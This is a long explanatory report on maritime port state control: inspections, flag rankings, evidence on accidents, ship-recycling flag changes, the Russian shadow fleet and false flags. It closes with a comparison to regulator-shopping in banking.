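1. Before a ship arrives, officials look it up in a shared database, which contains the results of its earlier inspections in all the member countries.
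2. The database classes the ship as high, standard or low risk. The criteria are its type, age and flag, the records of its operating company and of the organisation that certified it, and its own deficiencies and detentions over the previous 36 months.
3. An inspector checks the certificates and looks around the ship. If its condition doesn't seem to match its papers, the inspector examines the equipment and the crew's working conditions in more detail.
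4. The inspector records each deficiency, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and sets a deadline for fixing it.
5. If the deficiencies are clearly dangerous to people or the environment, the port detains the ship until the owner has dealt with them.
6. If member countries detain a ship repeatedly, they can ban it from all ports in the region.

A ship's risk class determines how often inspectors board it. *Cumulative Analysis of Port State Control Based on Paris MoU Inspections* (Bolat and Alpaslan, 2021) explains that Paris MoU members originally aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited them. Since 2011 they have aimed to inspect every visiting foreign ship, with risky ships inspected every six months and others less often. In 2019 they carried out about 17,900 inspections, found deficiencies in just over half, detained 526 ships and banned 27.

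Detention is an unusually quick penalty. The ship is already in port, so the inspector needs no trial or help from a foreign court, and the owner loses money every day the ship stays there. Worldwide, 3.6% of inspections led to detention in 2025, and the average detained ship lost 5.6 days, according to RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*. For a ship that earns $20,000 a day, that is $112,000 in lost income, before the cost of repairs.

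### No more favourable treatment

An owner might still try to escape a convention by registering in a country that has not ratified it. The main safety and pollution conventions prevent this by requiring members to give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member countries. If France has ratified a pollution convention and a ship's flag state has not, French inspectors still hold the ship to the convention's standards.

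A convention can't bind a flag state that has not joined it, but a port state that has joined can require visiting ships to meet the convention's standards as a condition of using its ports. This removes much of the commercial advantage of staying outside the convention. Ships from non-member states may also face longer inspections because they lack the certificates that members issue. However, a port state can't enforce a convention that it has not ratified itself.

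### White, grey and black lists

The Paris members also publish an annual ranking of flags. For the 2019 lists, they took 7% as a normal detention rate and tested whether each flag's record over three years was clearly better or worse. If N is the number of inspections, a flag went on the black list if its ships had more detentions than

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

and on the white list if they had fewer than

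0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

Flags between the two limits were grey. The square root allows for luck, which matters more when there are few inspections. A flag with 400 inspections was white with up to 19 detentions and black with 37 or more. A flag with 30 inspections, the minimum for a ranking, could not reach the white list even with no detentions.

The minimum prevents some silly results. Inspectors boarded only one Nigerian ship in 2019 and detained it, which gave Nigeria a detention rate of 100%. Even Switzerland had a rate of 23%, from 22 inspections. The figures for the ten flags with the most detentions are more useful, and eight of them appear here:

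| Flag | Inspections, 2019 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 1,568 | 25 | 1.6% |
| Malta | 1,507 | 31 | 2.1% |
| Liberia | 1,472 | 35 | 2.4% |
| Cyprus | 726 | 20 | 2.8% |
| Panama | 2,026 | 92 | 4.5% |
| Togo | 151 | 22 | 14.6% |
| Moldova | 131 | 20 | 15.3% |
| Comoros | 127 | 21 | 16.5% |
| All flags | about 17,900 | 526 | 2.9% |

All eight flags appeared on the transport workers' list of flags of convenience at some point, but they don't belong in one group. Togo, Moldova and the Comoros together accounted for about 2% of the inspections and 12% of the detentions.

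The lists were also fairly lenient, because they were based on a detention rate of 7% when the actual rate was 2.9%. A flag with 120 detentions in 2,000 inspections over three years, a rate of 6%, could still have been white. That helps to explain why 41 of the 70 ranked flags were white, 16 grey and 13 black.

### Why some open registries raised their standards

A flag's rank affects every ship that flies it, because a ship's risk class depends partly on its flag. A careful owner under a black-listed flag faces more inspections because of other owners' bad ships, and so has a reason to leave. A registry that depends on fees can lose more money when such owners leave than when it turns away the worst ships.

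The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre similarly argues in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that a new open registry often starts with low standards to attract ships, then raises them when ports, unions or customers start to exclude ships that fall short. The registry raises them only enough to avoid exclusion, so the result is a race to the middle instead of to the bottom.

The shipping industry argues that the largest open registries have now caught up. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including inspection records and the conventions they have ratified. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore.

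The association's members use these registries, so it is not neutral, but the European detention rates support most of its claim. In 2019, Panama's rate was well above average, while the rates for Liberia, Malta and the Marshall Islands were below average. Academic rankings also show no clear split between open and traditional flags. Bolat and Alpaslan cite a 2014 safety index in which ships from Panama, Malta and the Bahamas scored relatively low, as did ships from the United States, Norway and Greece.

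A low detention rate doesn't prove that a registry supervises its ships well. Inspectors detain old, small ships more often than new, large ones, so a registry with a young fleet will look good even if its officials do little. But choosing younger ships is part of how a registry improves. If it refuses the oldest ships to protect its rank, the lists have had their intended effect on that registry.

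The improvement is also limited to what inspectors can check on board. Owners still use open registries to pay less tax and hire cheaper crews, and safety inspections don't prevent either. Since 2013 inspectors have been able to enforce a convention on seafarers' working conditions, covering matters such as unpaid wages and hours of rest, but it doesn't require owners to match the wages of a high-wage country such as Norway.

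### Do inspections make ships safer?

We can't tell from detention rates whether inspections make ships safer, because inspectors target risky ships. If they got better at targeting, the detention rate would rise even if the world's fleet was no worse. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports that detentions have risen by about 70% in five years while the number of inspections stayed flat. The figure comes from Survitec, which sells safety equipment, and the rise could reflect worse ships, stricter inspectors or a return to normal after the pandemic.

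Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, followed individual ships from one inspection to the next, using 4,080 Swedish observations from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported deficiencies was 63% lower at the next inspection. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, since a ship with an unusually bad result will often have a more ordinary one the next time. A comparison with uninspected ships would show how much of the drop was due to inspection, but deficiencies are counted only during inspections.

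The same three researchers later studied 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2009, with less encouraging results. More than 70% of gas carriers that had deficiencies at one inspection had fewer at the next, but only about 55% of general cargo ships did. Problems also tended to recur. A ship with faulty safety or fire equipment was about 17 percentage points more likely than a comparable ship to have the same kind of fault at the next inspection. Mejia and colleagues suggest that some owners may leave a fault unrepaired because they think it is unlikely to lead to detention.

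Fewer deficiencies matter mainly if they lead to fewer accidents. Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, combined about 183,000 inspections with 11,000 accidents, mostly from 1999 to 2004, and estimated each ship's probability of an accident from its age, size, type, flag, owner and inspections. The result depended on how bad the accident was:

| Severity of accident | Yearly probability, uninspected ships | Yearly probability, inspected ships | Estimated effect of inspections |
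|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious (a death, loss of the ship or major pollution) | 0.9% | 0.4% | Lower risk |
| Serious | 0.9% | 2.1% | Mostly none |
| Less serious | 0.7% | 1.3% | Mostly none |

Inspected ships in the last two rows had higher accident rates, as one would expect if inspectors were choosing risky ships. Knapp estimates that each inspection could lower a ship's risk of a very serious accident by about 5%. This seems to mean percentage points over six years for an unusually dangerous ship, because the average ship's risk over that period was only about 3.5%.

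The estimate has several weaknesses. Some ships counted as uninspected had probably been inspected in Asia, because the Tokyo agreement, which covers much of the region, did not share its data. A ship that sinks in the first year can't be inspected in the next five, so lost ships will tend to have few inspections even if inspections do nothing. This might explain part of the result for very serious accidents. When Knapp compared closely matched ships, the effect on very serious accidents remained significant only in Latin America. Detention had no measurable effect, although only 162 ships had an accident within six months of an inspection that led to detention.

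More recent data support the same conclusion. Heij and Knapp (2019), in *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, analysed 8,874 serious and very serious accidents between 2010 and 2014. Once they accounted for a ship's other characteristics, its past inspections and detentions barely helped predict its risk of an accident. Inspectors were most likely to detain older, smaller ships, while newer, larger ships were most likely to have accidents. They estimated that inspectors who also considered accident risk could find 30% to 50% more of the ships about to have an accident.

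Inspections could still be useful despite this result. If inspectors choose dangerous ships and then make them safer, the two effects can cancel out in the data. These studies also miss deterrence. An owner might repair a ship because an inspector could come aboard, even if none ever does. Comparing inspected and uninspected ships would not detect this effect, because the owners of both face the threat of inspection.

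The long decline in shipping losses can't settle the question either. Butt and colleagues attribute it partly to port inspections, but also to electronic charts and international cooperation on preventing pollution. Ships also gained satellite navigation over the same decades, and since 2002 nearly all large ships have needed a formal safety management system. The evidence that inspections get defects fixed is fairly good, and the registries' response to the lists makes sense, but the number of accidents prevented is much less certain.

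### Classification societies, insurers and cargo owners

Port inspectors see a ship for a few hours, usually with its main engine off, so they depend on private organisations that know it better. The most important are classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and survey them throughout their lives. Many flag states also delegate their official inspections to these societies, which allows a small country to run a registry of several thousand ships.

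Classification societies have a conflict of interest, because shipowners pay them and can switch to a competitor. Port authorities reduce this problem by recording each society's performance and using that record when they assign ships to risk classes. Owners value a society's approval mainly because insurers require it. Twelve mutual insurers, called P&I clubs, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims for pollution, injury and similar losses. A ship that loses its classification will normally lose this insurance too, and without insurance it can't enter most major ports.

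Cargo owners do their own checks, called vetting, because an accident can cost them money and embarrass them. Oil companies share inspection reports on tankers, and the mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto set up RightShip to assess the ships that carry their ore. Knapp found that ships inspected by RightShip had a 0.4% yearly probability of a very serious accident, compared with 1.3% for others, and that the difference remained significant after accounting for the ships' other characteristics. Tankers certified by the Green Award foundation had an even better record, at 0.03% against 0.6%, but the separate effect of certification was too uncertain to measure, and some of the difference may arise because good owners are more likely to seek a certificate.

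After joining 25 inspections and a safety audit, Knapp concluded that some tanker companies had designed their safety systems to satisfy the vetting questionnaire rather than to suit the work on board. Knapp estimated that the average tanker had 11 inspections of all kinds a year, at a total cost of $47,000. Inspectors mostly did not accept one another's results, so a tired crew might have to show the same equipment to several of them.

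All of these checks failed with the *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. The Italian classification society RINA had certified it, the oil company Total had vetted it and port inspectors had examined it several times. In 2012 France's highest court upheld the criminal convictions of RINA, Total and the ship's owner and manager. An organisation that approves ships for others has more reason to be careful if it can be held liable for the result.

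### The American double-hull rule

Port state control enforces standards that countries have agreed on, but a country with a large enough market can also set a new standard by itself, as the United States did in 1990. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. The act required new tankers to have a double hull, with a space between the outer hull and the oil, and gradually barred single-hull tankers from American waters.

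After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States required double hulls on any tanker that came to the country. The *Exxon Valdez* flew the American flag, so the rule was not a response to flags of convenience, but owners couldn't avoid it by changing a ship's flag. They also couldn't falsely claim to comply, since an inspector can see whether a ship has a second hull.

Some tanker companies threatened to avoid American ports because of the new law. Shell announced in 1990 that it would keep its own tankers out of most of them, mainly because the law exposed owners to potentially unlimited liability for spills. But the United States was the world's largest oil importer, and the trade continued. In 1992 the IMO adopted a similar requirement for new tankers worldwide, although it accepted alternative designs that the United States did not.

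Knapp found no significant link between double hulls and the probability of an accident. This isn't surprising, because a second hull is meant to keep oil in after a collision or grounding and does little to prevent one.

A rule that covered only one market also left older tankers free to trade elsewhere while the international rules phased them out more slowly. The *Prestige*, a single-hull tanker that sank off Spain in November 2002, was carrying heavy fuel oil from the Baltic towards Asia. In 2003 the EU banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports, and less than two months later the IMO brought forward its own deadlines for phasing them out.

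## Which ships still escape, and why?

Ships still escape port control when inspectors choose the wrong ones to board, or when their owners have little to lose in the ports that inspect. The *Prestige* was only passing Spain, so Spanish inspectors had no chance to board it. Some owners change flags to attract fewer inspections. Others change flags shortly before scrapping a ship, to avoid EU rules on how ships are dismantled. Since 2022, hundreds of tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers outside the sanctions coalition, and Western ports and insurers have little power over them.

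### Changing flags to avoid inspection

A ship's flag and its classification society both affect how often inspectors board it, so an owner may gain by changing either. Researchers call these changes flag-hopping and class-hopping. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, analyzed six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. Ships were more likely to make these changes if they were in relatively bad condition or had made them before. According to Merika, Merika and Syriopoulos, in *Global Port Detentions*, Fan and colleagues found in 2014 that inspections also make a ship more likely to leave its national registry.

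These results are consistent with owners changing flags to dodge inspectors, but they don't prove it. Owners may sell worn ships more often, and a buyer may prefer another flag for ordinary reasons such as tax. A registry may also expel a bad ship to protect its own rank, which forces the owner to find another flag.

Changing flags also has a limited effect in Europe, because the Paris system counts a ship's own record as well as its flag, and officials can trace that record through the ship's IMO number, which stays with the hull for life. Changing flags should work better where inspectors look at little besides the flag. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports that some regional agreements use no risk profiles and aim to inspect as few as 10% of each flag's ships a year.

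An owner can also keep the flag and change the route. Sabine Knapp, who has studied accidents and inspections for two decades, told TradeWinds that some of the most dangerous ships end up in the Indian Ocean because stricter regions such as Europe and the United States force them out. Detention rates in 2023 ranged from more than 4% in the Asia-Pacific region to 0.61% in Latin America. A 2014 comparison that Merika and colleagues cite found Latin America's inspections less effective than those in Europe and Asia, so its low detention rate may not mean that it receives better ships.

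### Why inspectors miss the ships that have accidents

Many dangerous ships call at ports that carry out inspections, but inspectors don't board them. *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests* (Knapp and van de Velden, 2024) combined data on 790,000 inspections from 2013 to 2021, 50,000 incidents and 132,000 ships. Of the ships that had serious or very serious incidents in 2020 or 2021, more than 70% had not been inspected in the year of the incident, and only 2.5% had been detained.

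The 70% figure may make the targeting look worse than it was. The pandemic reduced inspections in both years, and inspectors can't reach every ship even in a normal year, so choosing ships at random would also have missed a large share. But inspectors are supposed to do much better than chance, and Heij and Knapp found that past detentions predict accidents poorly.

Knapp and van de Velden tested more than 400 possible risk factors. The best predictors of detentions and deficiencies were the ship's size and age, its deficiencies over the previous year, and how long its owner and its safety management company had existed. TradeWinds reports that a follow-up study estimated that better models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Knapp said flags are not important for predicting future incidents.

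If that is right, removing the flag from the formula would improve targeting, but registries would then have less reason to turn away bad ships.

Detention records are also of some use. The Nordic Association of Marine Insurers found in 2018 that, among ships under 10,000 gross tonnes, those detained in the previous three years were seven to nine times as likely as the others to become total losses. The study covered only smaller ships and total losses, which may explain why it found a stronger link than Knapp's work on incidents of all severities.

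More inspections would not necessarily help. About half of all inspections worldwide find no deficiency. The average tanker in Knapp's earlier data was already inspected almost every month, so one more inspection would probably prevent less than the first inspection of a neglected cargo ship.

In *Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance*, Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos (2026) found that the share of inspections ending in detention tended to be higher after a month of high freight rates. They used monthly data from Europe and the Asia-Pacific from 2010 to 2021. One would expect owners to be most careful when rates are high, because a detained ship then loses more money per day.

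They suggest that in good times owners postpone maintenance and keep old ships that they would otherwise scrap. This makes sense because high rates raise the cost of a week in the repair yard and a week in detention equally, but an owner who repairs the ship is certain to lose the time, while one who doesn't may never be detained. An owner who waits for rates to fall can also do the repair when lost days cost less.

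The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Monthly totals don't show what any one owner did, and some of the data series drift over time, so they can correlate even if they are unrelated. But the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1257/2013* (2025), a review of the EU's ship recycling law, also reports that scrapping dropped sharply in 2022, partly because high freight rates made old ships profitable to run.

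### The last voyage

Workers cut up most large ships on beaches in South Asia. *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026), by NGO Shipbreaking Platform, which campaigns against the practice, counts 321 ships scrapped worldwide that year, 214 of them in South Asia. Eleven workers died in the region's yards.

Since the end of 2018 the EU has required owners of large EU-flagged ships to scrap them in yards on an approved list. By the end of 2023 the list had 45 yards, mostly in Europe and Türkiye and none in South Asia. Compliance is expensive because scrapyards pay for ships, and South Asia's beach yards pay the most. In 2023 they offered more than €500 per tonne of a bulk carrier's or tanker's own weight, compared with €280–340 in Türkiye and €84–102 in the EU. Selling an average ship to a South Asian yard instead of a European one can earn the owner over €1.5 million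 more.

An owner can avoid the rule in three steps:

1. The owner sells the ship to a "cash buyer", a dealer in old ships. Such dealers handle about 80% of sales for scrap.
2. The dealer registers the ship in a country such as the Comoros, Palau or St Kitts and Nevis. According to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience*, these registries compete to sell cheap, short-term "last voyage" packages and don't even require a shell company.
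3. The ship sails to the beach. The EU's rule no longer applies, because its trigger is the flag.

Between 2013 and 2023, 324 ships left an EU flag less than a year before a yard scrapped them. On paper the law has worked almost perfectly, since nearly every ship that still had an EU flag at the end went to an approved yard. The European Commission therefore prefers to count the ships that had an EU flag one year earlier:

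| Year of scrapping | Ships in approved yards | Ships in other yards | Share in approved yards | Share by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 30 | 33% | 13% |
| 2020 | 36 | 33 | 52% | 45% |
| 2021 | 35 | 29 | 55% | 25% |
| 2022 | 24 | 12 | 67% | 46% |
| 2023 | 25 | 4 | 86% | 79% |

The improvement is real but is based on few ships, and the largest ones made much progress only in 2023. The one-year measure also does not count owners who change the flag 13 months ahead.

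The gas carrier *Seapeak Asia*, for example, changed its flag from Spain to the Bahamas in September 2025 and to St Kitts and Nevis in December, then went to a beach in Bangladesh. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform believes the flag changes were meant to avoid the EU's rule. Citing local sources, it reports that two workers died as the ship came ashore.

Port inspections can do little about this, because detention costs an owner the ship's future earnings, and a ship on its way to the scrapyard will earn only its price as steel.

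The Commission anticipated the problem, and its 2012 proposal would have penalised a ship's previous owner if the ship went to an unapproved yard within six months of being sold out of an EU flag. Some member states objected, and legislators dropped the clause. An owner could have waited out the six months, but keeping an old ship in service or at anchor costs money, so the clause would probably have deterred some sales.

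The EU can also reduce what owners save by changing flags. The Commission has proposed adding two Indian beaching yards to the approved list, which would give owners a lawful way to get prices closer to South Asian levels. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *European Commission Must Not Approve Beaching Yards on the Updated EU List* objects that this would approve the practice the list was meant to exclude. The Commission's own evaluation found that several Indian yards had invested heavily in safety and pollution control to qualify. Whether the proposal is a concession or a success depends on how much these two yards have changed.

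### The shadow fleet

The shadow fleet consists of tankers, mostly old and with obscure owners, that carry oil from countries under sanctions, chiefly Russia, Iran and Venezuela. It grew after Russia invaded Ukraine, from just over 100 ships at the start of 2022 to more than 400 by mid-2023, according to New Strategy Center's *The Shape of Putins Shadows* (2026). In December 2022 the EU banned imports of Russian crude by sea, and the G7 countries and their partners barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude for other buyers unless it sold for $60 a barrel or less.

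Estimates for 2026 differ because people count different things. The British government said in July that more than 700 ships carried three quarters of Russia's sanctioned oil (Cook, 2026, *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*). *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers*, from the maritime data company Windward, counts more than 1,000 tankers under Western sanctions, including those in the Iranian and Venezuelan trades. The ships are also old, with an average age of 20.2 years in 2025, compared with 15 for mainstream tankers, according to Freight News' *Shadow tanker fleet expands*.

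The G7's price cap, like port inspections, relied on ships needing something that the enforcing countries controlled. Cargo ships need ports such as Rotterdam, and tankers carrying Russian oil were expected to need Western insurance and finance. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the cap lost much of its force once Russia had built up its own ships and services, at a reported cost of $14 billion. The tankers load in Russia and unload mainly in Asia, so they pass close to Denmark and Britain without needing to call there. The law of the sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through coastal waters. The countries along the route would suffer from a spill, but they have no routine chance to inspect the ships.

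The tanker *Midag* shows how such a ship adapts. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) traces it through the year:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early May | As the *Midas*, under Panama's flag, it loaded at the Russian oil terminal of Kozmino |
| 19 May | The United States put it under sanctions for carrying Iranian oil |
| July | It became the *Midag* and began falsely claiming the flag of Zimbabwe |
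| July to October | It stayed off Sri Lanka almost continuously |
| 13 November | EU forces boarded it in the Mediterranean, confirmed the false flag and let it go |

By November the ship also had a new registered owner, and an industry database listed no liability insurer for it. Its three idle months off Sri Lanka suggest that sanctions made it harder to employ, although there might have been another reason.

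### False flags

A ship flies a false flag when it claims a country's registration without that country's authorisation. Some owners forge certificates, and others buy them from fake national registry websites. The IMO's count of falsely flagged ships rose from 529 in April 2026 to 587 in November, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Almost 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags, including some that have no international registry.

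Enforcement caused part of this growth. Western governments pressed registries to expel sanctioned tankers, and Panama alone removed hundreds. *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance*, a paper by the marine insurers' association IUMI, attributes the rise in false flags between 2022 and 2025 to these expulsions and to tighter sanctions.

Cameroon's registry expelled 38 tankers in one day in May 2026. Windward later found that 24 of them were still broadcasting a Cameroonian flag. Five had switched to Sierra Leone's flag, four to Equatorial Guinea's, two to Russia's and one to Myanmar's, and the other two had an unknown flag. The 38 ships had changed flags a total of 117 times over three years.

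Small countries don't always know what their ship registries are doing, because many hire private companies to run them. Equatorial Guinea's flag covers 38 sanctioned tankers, which make up 95% of its registered tonnage. Thirty-six of them joined in 2026. Windward could not establish who was running the registry. A Turkish company claimed on its website to run it, but said its contract had been suspended.

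### What enforcement has achieved

Sanctions on individual ships have made the shadow fleet's oil trade slower and more expensive, but they have not stopped it. The EU and the UK have sanctioned more than 650 ships since the end of 2023, yet RUSI estimates that the fleet still carries nearly 70% of Russia's seaborne crude and earns the country about $85 billion a year.

Insurance checks have become less effective for the same reason as the price cap. Russian state-owned insurers now cover more of these tankers, and the ports those tankers use accept this coverage. It is unclear whether these insurers would pay for a large spill off Denmark. The *Midag* apparently had no insurer.

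Removing ships from registries has had the unplanned benefit of exposing them to boarding. A falsely flagged ship is legally stateless, so it loses the right of innocent passage, and Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board it to check its nationality. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow fleet tankers in the first 11 months of 2026, according to gCaptain's *Western Allies to Weigh More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russia's Shadow Fleet* (2026). That is only about 2% of the fleet by the British estimate, though the risk of seizure may also deter other owners.

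A navy can have the power to board a ship without having the power to seize it. On 1 December 2026 Spanish naval personnel boarded the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it sail on. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 doesn't by itself permit a seizure over sanctions. The EU mission can pass what it learned to the authorities at the ship's destination, but that helps only if those authorities want to act.

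Navies also have too few ships and crews for frequent boardings, and Russia may respond. In May 2025 it sent a fighter jet when Estonia's navy tried to divert a tanker for inspection, and the Estonians gave up.

Owners have reacted to the boardings by moving their tankers to Russia's flag. About 98 tankers switched in 2025 and 2026, and more than a fifth of the tankers under Western sanctions are now Russian-flagged, according to Windward. A warship can't board these ships as stateless, and detaining one could start a confrontation with Russia. Windward says the switching is accelerating, but RUSI says it slowed after January 2026 because Russia doesn't want open responsibility for hundreds of ageing tankers, any of which could cause a major spill.

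Unlike most ships under flags of convenience, these tankers have an obvious genuine link to their flag state, Russia. They carry Russian oil, and many use Russian insurers and Russia's classification society. This link hasn't made them easier for other countries to inspect. But Russian registration does make Russia answerable for their condition under international law, which a false registration in Zimbabwe did not.

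### When a port has nothing to withhold

Poor targeting is the easiest of these failures to repair, because the ships come to port and inspectors could use data they already have to choose better which ones to inspect. Owners who escape by changing flags or routes are harder to reach. A port can punish an owner only by withholding something the owner still needs, such as entry, insurance or customers. The owner of a shadow tanker that carries Russian cargo to Asian buyers under Russian insurance needs very little from Europe. The owner of a European cargo ship may need Europe's ports for 25 years, but no longer needs them for that ship after selling it for scrap.

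A government could act earlier on ships that will be scrapped, while they still call at its ports. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform favours a financial incentive that would cover every ship calling at EU ports, whatever its flag. For example, a port could collect a small charge at each visit and refund the money when an approved yard dismantles the ship. An owner who changed the flag before the last voyage and used an unapproved yard would lose the refund. For a ship that made 20 visits a year for 20 years, the charge would have to be €3,750 per visit to match a price difference of €1.5 million, ignoring interest. The charge would not affect tankers that never call at the ports collecting it.

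## What worked against regulator-shopping in banking and tax?

Automatic exchange of bank information between tax authorities has the best measured record against regulator-shopping, the practice of choosing a supervisor or a country for its lighter treatment. It reduced foreigners' deposits in tax havens by roughly a tenth to a quarter. Governments have also tried vetoes on changing supervisor, supervision of whole banking groups, public lists of countries and a common minimum tax, but the evidence on these is much more uneven.

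### Choosing a bank supervisor

American banks can choose who supervises them by choosing a national or state charter, or licence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises banks with a national charter. State banking departments supervise banks with a state charter, alongside a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC and most state departments charge the banks they supervise, so they lose income when a bank leaves.

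All these supervisors rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). A rating of 3 or worse brings more frequent examinations and often higher fees and orders to change. Lenient supervisors are hard to identify from the ratings, because weak banks may seek them out.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by studying banks that had no choice of examiner. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated in examining many healthy state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The paper compares the ratings each side gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

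Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital during the federal turns, and their lending grew at the same pace under either examiner. Banks that federal examiners judged much more harshly than state examiners did were more likely to get into severe trouble later. State examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high and in states that spent little on training them. The researchers found no sign that examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job, and fewer examiners moved into finance in the lenient states.

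The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) objected to an earlier version of the study. It argued that state and federal examiners consult each other constantly and often settle a rating together, so nobody can attribute the rating to one side. But consultation should bring the two sets of ratings closer, so it can't easily explain such a large gap. CSBS had a better objection, which was that a harsher rating isn't necessarily correct. Some banks' later troubles suggest that the federal examiners were often right, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove state leniency caused those troubles.

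Before state and federal regulators began taking turns, they had overseen these banks at the same time, so the study could also test what happened when joint oversight ended. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks with similar federally supervised ones for two years before and after the change. After it, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, spent less on overheads and reported fewer bad loans. Taking turns saved the banks money but also made supervision more lenient. Joint examination seems to prevent that leniency, assuming the stricter examiner prevails when both are present.

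### Banks that switched

In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) used examinations from 1993 to 2012 to study smaller banks that chose their regulator by switching between national and state charters. About 12% of examinations of national banks that kept their charters ended in a rating of 3 or worse, compared with 6% for those that had just switched to a state charter. Among state banks, the figures were 13% for those that kept their charters and 3% for those that had just switched to a national one.

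Supervisors are supposed to turn away troubled applicants, which could explain the difference. Rezende therefore looked at supervisory fees, which depend on a bank's size and vary between the OCC and the states. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank reaches $50 million in assets. A bank that switches to save on fees isn't necessarily healthier than one that stays. Using fees, Rezende estimated that switching in either direction cut the chance of a bad rating from 12–14% to almost zero. Simpler methods give a fall of 4 to 9 percentage points. The larger estimate may be too large, since much of the gap comes from the form of the statistical model.

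Banks that had switched supervisors in the previous four years were also more likely to fail than other banks with the same ratings. Their chance of failing within a year was 0.74%, compared with 0.27% for the others. Their new supervisors had apparently rated them too generously.

Supervisors may be lenient with banks that switch to them, either to attract banks or because they don't yet know the new ones well. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had already noticed significant weaknesses. The OCC did not complete a full examination until June 2008, when it gave the bank a 5, the worst rating. Silverton failed in 2009. Banks can also have good reasons to switch. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) found that some banks improved their performance by moving to a supervisor that suited a new strategy.

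In July 2009, federal and state supervisors issued a joint statement against banks switching supervisors to escape a bad rating or a penalty (FFIEC, 2009). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by banning a switch while a bank is under a significant enforcement action, unless the supervisor that took the action does not object. According to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012), the bank must also send its application to its current federal supervisor, so the new supervisor can learn what the current one knows about the bank.

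The ban applies only once there is an order or a written agreement, so a bank that expects one can switch regulators first. Colonial Bank left the OCC in 2008 while the agency was still preparing to downgrade it, and failed the next year. The 2009 statement covers this case better, because under it the new supervisor should consult others about planned downgrades, but it is guidance rather than a prohibition.

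The Act also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks and had attracted the mortgage lender Countrywide in 2007. Granja and Leuz found in *The Death of a Regulator* that the agencies that replaced the OTS were stricter, and that its former banks then increased their lending to small businesses by about 10%. This is evidence against the common worry that removing a lenient regulator will restrict credit. Banks still switch regulators, though not always to find leniency. According to the Richmond Fed, most banks that have switched since the financial crisis have been small ones moving to state charters, partly because state regulators are easier to reach.

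### Moving money to countries with lighter rules

Banks can also choose where to do business. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2011) found strong evidence that banks moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. The data cover banks from 26 countries, whose claims on 120 others grew from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to almost $34 trillion in 2007. This tendency was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Banks apparently wanted fewer regulations in places where courts would still enforce their contracts.

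Banks may have made some of these loans because growth or profits happened to be higher where rules were lighter. If head office lends abroad, its home supervisor's rules still apply, so the bank escapes very little regulation. The arbitrage explanation fits best when a local subsidiary lends under local rules.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) found a similar pattern in 916 foreign takeovers of banks. The buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the countries of the banks they bought. In a later article, Karolyi concluded that such arbitrage is not always a cause for concern. A buyer from a strict country may bring better management, and its home supervisor may gain some oversight of the bank it buys.

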